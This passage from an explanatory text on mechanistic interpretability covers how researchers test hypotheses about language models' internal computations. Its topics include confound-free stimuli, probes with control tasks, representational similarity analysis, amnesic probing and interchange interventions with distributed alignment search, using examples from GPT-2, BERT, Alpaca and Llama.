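Before testing any steps, the researcher has to confirm that the network can do the task on the planned inputs. The measured accuracy depends on how answers are scored. In a widely studied task called indirect object identification, the model continues a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct answer is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for this model, but *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counted only 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, less than 1%.

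Much of the difference probably arises because Zhang and colleagues compared only the scores of the two names, so no other word could count as an error. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this comparison covers only part of the task, because the network also has to work out that a name should come next. A processing model of the choice between John and Mary does not explain why the network gives a name at all.

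### Building pairs and removing confounds

As with the sums of three numbers, the researcher then needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one variable of the processing model. "The Colosseum is in the country of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" have the same subject but different relations. Chughtai and colleagues analysed sets of prompts that kept either the subject or the relation constant.

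The prompts should not differ systematically in any other way that could produce the same result. If the correct name always came first in the sentence, a network could succeed by repeating the first name. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the correct name first in some prompts and second in others, across 15 sentence templates. They also used only names that form a single token, so later words stay at the same positions when the names change. How common the answers are also matters, as GPT-4's counting shows. If the answers were common numbers in one condition and rare numbers in the other, a difference between the conditions could come from frequency instead of the step under study.

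Some confounds are harder to see. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) discusses the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model may answer "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, or because her name looks Swedish. Pairing her with the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami does not separate these explanations, because his name also suggests the right country. The second pair in the table avoids this problem.

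| Prompt | Answer from memory | Guess from the name |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid Lindgren was born in | Sweden | Sweden |
| Haruki Murakami was born in | Japan | Japan |
| Emma Thompson was born in | England | England |
| Emma Watson was born in | France | England |

Emma Thompson and Emma Watson are English actors with English-looking names, but Watson was born in Paris. Guessing the country of birth from the name gives the same answer for both, so only a model that has learned the facts should get both right. If a small model answers "England" for Watson, it hasn't learned the fact, and the pair is useless for studying recall in that model. A full set would need many such pairs, with each country as the exception in some of them, so that the answer for exceptions isn't always "France".

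This confound affected influential experiments. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts from the CounterFact collection that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 answers probably relied on shortcuts such as names, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorized.

The researchers built new prompt sets to separate recall from guessing. To study guessing from shortcuts, they used invented people, whom no model could have learned about. To study recall, they chose well-known subjects and removed prompts whose wording or names suggested the answer. They also required the answer to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". Their filters missed some cases.

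In a repeat of the restoration experiment, feed-forward blocks in the middle layers stood out at the subject's last token for recalled facts, but not for shortcuts or guesses. They also stood out when the three kinds of prompt were mixed, although two thirds of the mixture did not involve recall. Someone who saw only the mixed result could wrongly conclude that the network handles all these prompts in the same way.

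The new sets also weaken some of the evidence for a look-up. Blocking the words outside the subject in early layers lowered the answer's probability by about 15% when the model recalled the answer and by 50% when it guessed. Geva and colleagues measured a 45% drop, which may therefore have come partly from prompts on which the model was guessing.

A researcher can also develop the processing model on some paraphrases and hold out others for the final test, which guards against steps that depend on one template. In tasks with several variables, the researcher can hold out combinations of values too. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) tested transformers on pairings of numbers and number bases that did not occur in training, and the models solved nearly all of them.

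### Inputs on which the processing model should fail

Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false.

Researchers have summarized GPT-2 small's method of identifying indirect objects in three steps: find all the names so far, remove the ones that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. On the original prompts, simply outputting the name that was not mentioned last would work equally well. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to the prompts, before John gives the drink. Both names then occur more than once, so the three-step algorithm removes both and has no name left to output.

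| Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Log-probability of Mary minus that of John | Equivalent preference for Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.48 | 97% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.12 | 89% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.23 | 77% |

GPT-2 small still prefers the right answer, so the three-step algorithm is at best incomplete. But the preference weakens with each additional Mary, which the simpler algorithm doesn't explain. The longer prompts might account for some of the decline. Nainani and colleagues also found that one head that normally suppresses the repeated name divided its attention between John and the second Mary. Repetition therefore seems to affect the model's choice, though not in the all-or-nothing way that the three steps describe.

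Nainani and colleagues also tested the known heads on their own, replacing the rest of the network's contributions with averages. On both kinds of longer prompt, these heads preferred the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, because the replacement had removed the information that Mary was repeated too, leaving only John to suppress. When the researchers searched for the components that handle the longer prompts, they found all the original ones, with additional connections from the new words. The list of components was therefore largely right, even though the description of the algorithm was wrong.

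The stimuli should also include inputs that the network gets wrong. A processing model that always computes the correct answer cannot predict these errors, however well it matches the successes. Zhang and colleagues examined four circuits for indirect object identification, each a subset of GPT-2 small's components and connections. With the rest of the network set to average activations, the circuits matched the full network on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

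One possible reason is that errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. Comparing errors with equally close correct answers reduced the gap in some other tasks, but a gap remained for all the indirect-object circuits. In a separate experiment, restoring selected attention heads at particular positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had evidently left out components that help determine the model's answers.

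Different failures can also test different steps. Vilas and colleagues note that a model may fail to state a fact because it never learned the fact or because the prompt's wording prevents it from using what it learned. In the attribute-extraction algorithm, the subject's list would lack the correct attribute in the first case, but in the second it could contain the attribute and the error could occur in a later step. A processing model that predicts the same activations in both cases is incomplete.

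### Starting from an algorithm or from components

In the approach described so far, the researcher writes down an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. A researcher can instead examine the network's components first, often with automatic search methods, and then work out what they do together.

The best argument for starting with an algorithm is that a list of components does not explain how they produce behaviour. He et al. give the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists mapped all its neurons and connections, but could not explain its behaviour from the map alone. Similarly, according to Vilas et al., neuroscientists long knew which brain areas process speech, but understood the role of each area better only after proposing the steps involved. Vilas et al. add that research without an explicit theory still involves assumptions about which components to measure and which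 behaviour to study, and that these assumptions are harder to check when they are unstated.

A network may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of, and a researcher who looks only for familiar variables may still find them in its activations. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, the transformers solved their task, and their activations contained the quantities from a sensible step-by-step solution, but the route to the answer that the researchers identified did not carry those quantities. Chughtai and colleagues, by contrast, arrived at their additive account by examining what individual heads contribute. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks do not clearly separate algorithm from implementation, so an explanation may not belong clearly to either level.

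Whether to start from candidate algorithms or from components depends on how precisely the researcher can specify the task. Arithmetic has a few well-known procedures, so *Arithmetic in the Wild* could write its candidate algorithms as causal models from the beginning. *Represented Is Not Computed* observes that the relations in ordinary language are rarely precise enough for that. In such cases, examining components may be the only way to get a first proposal. Vilas and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches and revising each level as evidence comes in from the others. An algorithm written to fit observed components will agree with the observations that suggested it, so the researcher needs new inputs to test it.

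## Reading a step's result from activations

A researcher who has a processing model and a set of stimuli can calculate the value of every intermediate variable for each stimulus. The next task is to find where those values appear in the network. The simplest methods compare the calculated values with recorded activations, without changing the network.

### Training and testing a probe

To look for x+y in the version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers, a researcher runs the model on several hundred prompts and records the vector at one position after one layer. Each recorded vector $h$ gets the correct value of x+y as its label. The researcher uses most of the vectors to fit a linear regression:

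$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h + b$$

The probe multiplies the 768 numbers in $h$ by the weights $w$, sums the results and adds a constant $b$. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat{s}$ comes as close as possible to x+y. The researcher must then test the probe on the remaining vectors, because 769 adjustable numbers can fit several hundred arbitrary labels exactly. Repeating the procedure for all 72 combinations of layer and position shows where x+y is readable.

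To predict a category, such as a word's part of speech, a linear probe calculates a score for each possible category and converts the scores into probabilities, $\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$. A more flexible probe is a small neural network, $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

The main argument for linear probes is that the network's own components start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily read whatever a linear probe can read. A more flexible probe may compute something that the network never does. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. But a network may also store a variable in a form that no linear probe can read.

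Even a linear probe can do part of the computation. If a vector holds x along one direction and y along another, the probe can add them and output x+y, even if the network never computes that sum. Researchers can check for this by fitting probes to quantities that no candidate step computes, such as x−y or 2x+y. If these probes are just as accurate, the probe for x+y is probably just reading x and y and adding them.

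The last digit of x+y is a stricter target. If a vector holds only separate copies of x and y, each score of a linear probe is the sum of a term that depends on x and a term that depends on y. The score for the digit 0 minus the score for the digit 5 then has the same form, $D = a(x) + b(y)$. To classify correctly, the probe needs $D$ to be positive for the pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5), whose sums end in 0, and negative for (0, 5) and (5, 0), whose sums end in 5. But the first two values of $D$ have the same total as the last two, so no linear probe can get all four pairs right. If a linear probe does succeed, the vector must contain features that depend on x and y jointly, though even a network with random weights may produce such features.

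### Control tasks

A probe's high score means little until the researcher knows how well the same kind of probe does on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang tested this with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, ELMo shouldn't represent them, and the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

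If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on arbitrary ones, its selectivity is only 5 points. The probe could have got most of its score by memorizing which tag goes with which word, so the 97% is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found almost exactly these numbers for a popular kind of flexible probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
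|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Flexible, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Flexible, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. Selectivity is a reason to prefer the linear probe, or at least a much smaller flexible one. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

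Later researchers accepted the need for a control but criticized this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which therefore rewards pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but another comparison there gave the opposite result. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the amount of data needed to transmit the labels together with the probe, so a probe's complexity counts against it. Selectivity has remained in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the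 Inside* (2026) still presents it as a baseline for probes.

A control is only useful if it matches the shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was an activation's position in the reasoning. The researchers recorded activations while two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, then used probes to predict whether patching an activation into another run would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early an activation came.

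For one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between a label and its activation. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, and all 50 beat their own controls. This is good evidence that the activations carry information about success beyond what position alone provides. But the probes predict success rather than an intermediate variable like x+y, so they can identify useful activations without revealing what values those activations hold.

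### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether inputs that are similar according to a processing model also have similar activations. It came from brain imaging. *Representational maps in the brain* describes early work by Kriegeskorte and colleagues that compared human fMRI with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Researchers can't match each human measurement to a monkey neuron, but they can measure how much the responses to any two pictures differ within each species, then compare those differences between species.

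The researcher gives the adding network four inputs: A = (2, 1, 3), B = (3, 1, 7), C = (6, 1, 4) and D = (8, 1, 9). For A to D in order, x+y is 3, 4, 7 and 9, and y+z is 4, 8, 5 and 10. The researcher calculates how much each pair of inputs differs in each sum, then measures the distance between the pair's activation vectors at one location. The distances below are invented.

| Pair | Difference in x+y | Difference in y+z | Distance between activations |
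|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| A, C | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| A, D | 6 | 6 | 3.0 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| B, D | 5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| C, D | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |

Each column contains the entries of a dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every stimulus. Researchers usually compare two matrices with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two columns. The activations order the pairs as x+y does, except that the pairs A, B and C, D are swapped. These two pairs are each off by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.94$. For y+z, the squared differences add up to 38 and $\rho$ is −0.09. The location seems to represent x+y.

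But y is 1 in all four inputs, so any two inputs differ in x by as much as they differ in x+y. A location that holds only x would get the same correlation. Adding (1, 2, 3) to the set would help distinguish x from x+y, because it has the same x+y as A but a different x. Four stimuli are also too few for a convincing test. They can be matched to the activations in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation would arise by chance 1 time in 24. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, which give 276 pairs.

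Confounded stimuli are a problem in published research too. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show that two systems that classify objects can easily get high similarity scores while relying on different features. For example, if all the animals in a set of pictures are furry and all the vehicles are smooth, a system that uses shape and one that uses texture will both separate animals from vehicles, so their matrices may correlate strongly. The researchers recommend studies that manipulate the images to test hypotheses, for example by giving a vehicle the texture of fur.

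The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) are 2.8 apart in ordinary distance, but a measure that compares only their directions treats them as identical. If length encodes the sum, that measure won't detect differences in the sum. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues partly for this reason that RSA cannot establish that two systems share a mechanism.

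Unlike probing, RSA requires no fitting, so there is no probe that could learn the task. However, a distance calculated from all 768 numbers mostly reflects whatever varies most. If x+y occupies one direction with little variation, a probe can find it but RSA misses it.

### Information that the network doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, like Geiger and colleagues, examined whether networks use the information that probes can read. They trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks trained on 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Tense couldn't help the first group with the task because it never varied.

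The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.9% when the network had been trained normally and 82.8% when it had been trained on past tense alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense was already in the word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the scores were much lower but still nearly equal, at 63.8% and 63.1%. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show whether the task required tense.

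Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, examined use more directly by removing the information and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

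$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

after which $w \cdot h'$ is always zero. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can do damage.

They applied the method to BERT's last layer, where the original model predicted about 94% of words correctly. (BERT could see the word it had to predict, which makes this task much easier than its usual one.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
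|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions depend on the directions that encode part of speech, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing the directions for phrase starts did no damage, although the probe had identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy. The result for grammatical dependency is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, but a sample of six is too small to detect any but a very strong correlation.

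The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers lowered its accuracy somewhat, so BERT may use them there. Amnesic probing removes only what linear probes can find, and it can delete other information that correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that a property was easier to read from later layers after they had removed it. Like other ablations, amnesic probing can show that certain directions matter but not what values they hold.

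### The language-processing pipeline in BERT

Traditional language software first labels each word's part of speech, then works out the grammar, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. In a well-known probing study, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that these kinds of information become readable in BERT in roughly the same order.

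They trained a series of probes for each kind of label. The first probe received only the input vectors, the next also received layer 1, and so on. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement from adding layer $l$, the expected layer is the average layer weighted by improvement:

$$\bar{l} = \frac{\sum_l l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_l \Delta_l}$$

For example, if the scores with zero, one, two and three layers are 80, 86, 90 and 92, the improvements are 6, 4 and 2, and the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×4 + 3×2)/12, or about 1.7. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the general order was parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

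Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto as a place. They labelled it as an organization, here a sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how BERT uses it.

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the measurements but disputed the interpretation. They found that the expected layer depends on how far apart the relevant words are. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 for short distances and 6 for long ones, while names have 4 and 7. Dependencies come first at both distances. But if the test set contains mostly long dependencies and short names, the averages are close to 6 for dependencies and 4 for names, so names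 appear to come first. They found such a reversal for these two tasks. By changing the mix of distances, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

In amnesic probing experiments where BERT could see the word it had to predict, probes could read the word's part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Yet removing this information lowered BERT's prediction accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 percentage points. The original result still describes when certain labels become readable on average in certain test sets, but it is weak evidence for the order in which BERT computes or uses them.

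### What a successful reading justifies

If a probe performs well on new inputs and clearly outperforms its controls, a researcher can conclude that the activations contain the variable or something closely correlated with it. A high RSA correlation supports the same conclusion when the stimuli separate the competing variables, but it gives less information than a probe about which direction holds the variable.

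Ravichander and colleagues note that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. If x+y isn't present at a location, the network cannot be using it from there. But a failed linear probe rules out only forms of x+y that a linear probe can read. Ruling out other forms requires flexible probes and a lot of training data, and even then a probe may fail to learn to read a value that is present.

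Suppose a linear probe can read the last digit of x+y at the equals sign from layer 6 onwards but not before, while probes for arbitrary functions of x and y fail everywhere. The researcher can then say that this digit becomes linearly readable at that position in layer 6, which makes it the first place to intervene. These results don't show whether the network's answer depends on the digit, or whether the network also computes y+z.

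## Testing a step by exchanging activations between inputs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network's answer depends on a value that a probe can read. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, and replace the activation at one location with the activation from the same location on another input, the source. If that location supplies x+y to the rest of the network, the output should combine the source's x+y with the base's z.

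### Choosing the two inputs

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 6, 9). Without intervention, the network outputs 6 for the base and 19 for the source. After the exchange, the output depends on what the location supplied to the rest of the network.

| Information supplied by the location | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
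| y | 1 + 6 + 3 | 10 |
| z | 1 + 2 + 9 | 12 |
| x+y | (4 + 6) + 3 | 13 |
| x+z | (4 + 9) + 2 | 15 |
| y+z | 1 + (6 + 9) | 16 |
| x+y+z | 4 + 6 + 9 | 19 |

An output of 13 supports the processing model that adds x and y first, and 16 supports the one that adds y and z first. An output of 19 suggests that the location already holds the whole sum. An output of 6 is harder to interpret, because the network may keep a second copy of the value somewhere else. Any output not in the table, such as 14, would count against all these hypotheses.

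This source works well because the eight outputs are all different. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with the source (4, 5, 6), which is fine for showing the procedure but bad for comparing the two orders. Exchanging x+y gives (4+5)+3, or 12, and exchanging y+z gives 1+(5+6), also 12. The two predictions match whenever x and z change by the same amount between base and source, and here both rise by 3. With randomly chosen digits, this happens in about 7% of pairs, so it is worth calculating both predictions before running the network.

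The result would also be 13 if the location held x and y separately, before they are added, because the exchange replaces both. Determining whether the location holds their sum requires a further test that exchanges only part of the activation.

### Causal abstraction and interchange-intervention accuracy

One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the exchange with many pairs. Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the processing model, $b$ the base and $s$ the source. The hypothesis that location $L$ holds variable $V$ requires that

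$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

The left side is the network's output on $b$ when $L$ has its activation from $s$. The right side is the processing model's output on $b$ when $V$ has its value from $s$. The thousand possible inputs give a million pairs $(b, s)$ to check.

The processing model that adds x and y first also has to carry z forward unchanged until the second addition. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a second location that passes the same test for z. If the equation holds for every pair at both locations, the processing model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning interventions on one have the same effects as the matching interventions on the other. The network can still be far more complicated than the processing model. The location for x+y may even contain information about z, as long as it doesn't affect the answer.

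Trained networks rarely pass for every pair. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the equation holds:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{exchanges after which the network gives the predicted output}}{\text{all exchanges tested}}$$

If the network gives the predicted output after 850 of 1,000 exchanges, the IIA is 85%.

### Finding the right direction

Exchanging the activations of single neurons can fail even when the processing model is correct. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) shows this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true".

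For the input (0, 1), the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −1.2, which is below zero, so the answer is "false". For (1, 1), the hidden values are 0.60 and 1.28, and the result is just above zero, so the answer is "true". If the first hidden value holds the first input, putting the 0.60 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The prediction fails because each hidden value mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly equal to the first input. Exchanging that coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives the predicted answer.

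In this network the right rotation is known. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same researchers introduced, learns it. The simplest case exchanges one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors from the base and the source. The new vector $h'$ matches the source along $v$ and the base in every direction perpendicular to $v$. To exchange several directions at once, DAS multiplies both vectors by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates them without changing lengths or angles. It then replaces a chosen number of the base's coordinates with the source's and rotates the result back.

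For each training pair, the processing model determines what the network should answer after the exchange. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix, which starts out random, to make this answer more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. Unlike a probe, which looks for directions from which a value can be read, DAS looks for directions that control the answer in the predicted way. The original version of DAS requires the researcher to choose the layer, the position and the number of directions.

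### The hierarchical equality task

Geiger, Wu and their colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the network must decide whether (a=b)=(c=d). The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network until it made no errors, even on objects it had never seen.

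The table gives the IIA of three processing models for a network with 16 neurons per layer. The first computes a=b and c=d separately and then compares the results. The second computes only a=b as an intermediate result, and the third stores only which object a is.

| Intermediate results | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=b and c=d, found by DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| a=b only, found by DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
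| Identity of a, found by DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| a=b and c=d, best group of single neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |

Guessing would score about 50%, since there are only two answers. The first layer passes the test for both comparisons, but only along directions that combine several neurons. Scores in later layers are close to chance, probably because the network has already merged the two comparisons into its answer. The second processing model is compatible with the first, because a network that computes both comparisons also computes a=b. The second model reached 99% in a network with 32 neurons per layer. All these scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same kind of data used to train the rotation, so small differences between them mean little.

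The researchers then checked whether the directions for a=b held the result of a comparison or only the objects that a later layer would compare. They learned a second rotation inside the a=b subspace and tried to exchange only the identity of a. The IIA was 51%, so the network had apparently already compared the objects and discarded their identities.

The same check gave the opposite result in BERT, which judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car." DAS found directions in layer 9 that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But exchanging just one of the words within those directions also worked, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT was storing the two words separately, so relying on the first result alone would have placed the comparison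 too early in the network. In the adding network, the corresponding check would be to exchange x alone within the directions for x+y. If this changed the output on (1, 2, 3) to 4+2+3, or 9, the location would hold two separate numbers rather than their sum.

### Price brackets in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger network with 7 billion weights. Alpaca was an early instruction-following model based on Meta's LLaMA. The researchers told it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers also extended DAS to learn how many directions to exchange.

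They tested four processing models. Two compare the price with the limits. Another finds the midpoint between the limits and checks whether the price is close enough to it. The last carries both limits forward together and compares the price with them at the end. All four give correct answers, but they imply different results for exchanges. Suppose the base has limits of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 7, and the source has limits of 5 and 9 and a price of 9.50. Each price is above both of its limits, so exchanging the results of these comparisons leaves the answer at "no". Exchanging the midpoint changes it from 4 to 7, which is the base's price, so the answer should become "yes".

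| Intermediate result | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA with a learned rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | about 50% | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit | about 50% | 86% |
| Midpoint of the limits | about 60% | 70% |
| Both limits together | about 60% | 72% |

The results favour the comparisons with the limits. The best location before the end of the prompt was at a token shortly after the price, around layer 10, and the results of the comparisons later appeared at the last token. Alpaca is small and outdated by current standards, and the task has only two answers, but the study included several checks that are useful for judging any IIA.

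### What an IIA of 85% means

The first baseline for an IIA is the score of an exchange that has no effect. If the processing model predicts no change for 60% of the pairs, such an exchange scores 60% in a network that makes no errors. If the reported IIA is 85% and all of those pairs come out right, the other 25 points must come from the 40% of pairs where the answer should change, so the network made only 62.5% of the predicted changes. It is best to report these pairs separately. A random rotation is another baseline. When Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one at one of Alpaca's best locations, the IIA for the two comparisons fell from 83% to 53%.

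IIA also depends on the network's own accuracy. If a network answers 85% of ordinary inputs correctly, a processing model that never makes mistakes will usually not have an IIA much above 85%. It occasionally can, as Alpaca's 90% shows, because an exchange may put the network in a better state than its own computation did. Many researchers therefore use only inputs that the network answers correctly. This raised Alpaca's IIA for the two comparisons from 86% to 88%. When Wu and colleagues used only inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was 71%. They suggest that Alpaca uses the same steps on these inputs and narrowly misses the correct answer.

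An average of 85% can also hide a pattern in the failures. If 15% of the exchanges fail at random, the location may hold a noisy version of the variable. If the failures are exactly the pairs in which x+y is 10 or more, the network probably handles large sums differently, perhaps with a different algorithm.

Finally, the researcher needs to test the rotation on new inputs. Alpaca's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 94% with the training limits and 95% with the new ones. The rotation for the two comparisons also worked, with an IIA of 83%, when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". By contrast, a rotation trained on a LLaMA network with random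 weights reached an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in all such tests.

The best IIAs for Alpaca are the highest found across many combinations of layer and position, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A researcher can also use new inputs to avoid this bias, by choosing the location on one set of inputs and reporting its IIA on another.

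### Comparing methods on the same variables

Each study used its own tasks and inputs, which made it difficult to tell which methods worked best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on the same tasks, models and pairs of inputs. In one of its two tracks, each method has to find a given variable in a network's activations. The researchers kept only inputs that the network answered correctly.

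In one processing model for multiple-choice questions, the network first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the correct option is the third of A, B, C and D in the base input and the first of Q, R, S and T in the source input. Exchanging the position should change the base's answer to A, the first letter in the base. Exchanging the letter should change it to Q. If both questions used the letters A to D, either exchange should change the answer to A, so the test could not distinguish the position from the letter.

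The table gives the IIA at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Besides DAS, the researchers tried selecting individual numbers from the vector, exchanging the whole vector, and using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and they do so without using a processing model.

| Variable | DAS | Selected numbers | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole vector |
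|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option (questions about colours) | 91% | 73% | 65% | 68% |
| Position of the correct option (school science questions) | 84% | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Continent of a city | 83% | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Carried 1 in addition | 65% | 58% | 55% | 45% |

DAS gave the best results for most variables, which is unsurprising because it is the only one of these methods that uses the processing model to build its directions. Features from sparse autoencoders generally did no better than the plain numbers in the vector. This is disappointing for a popular method, although it only concerns variables that researchers had specified in advance.

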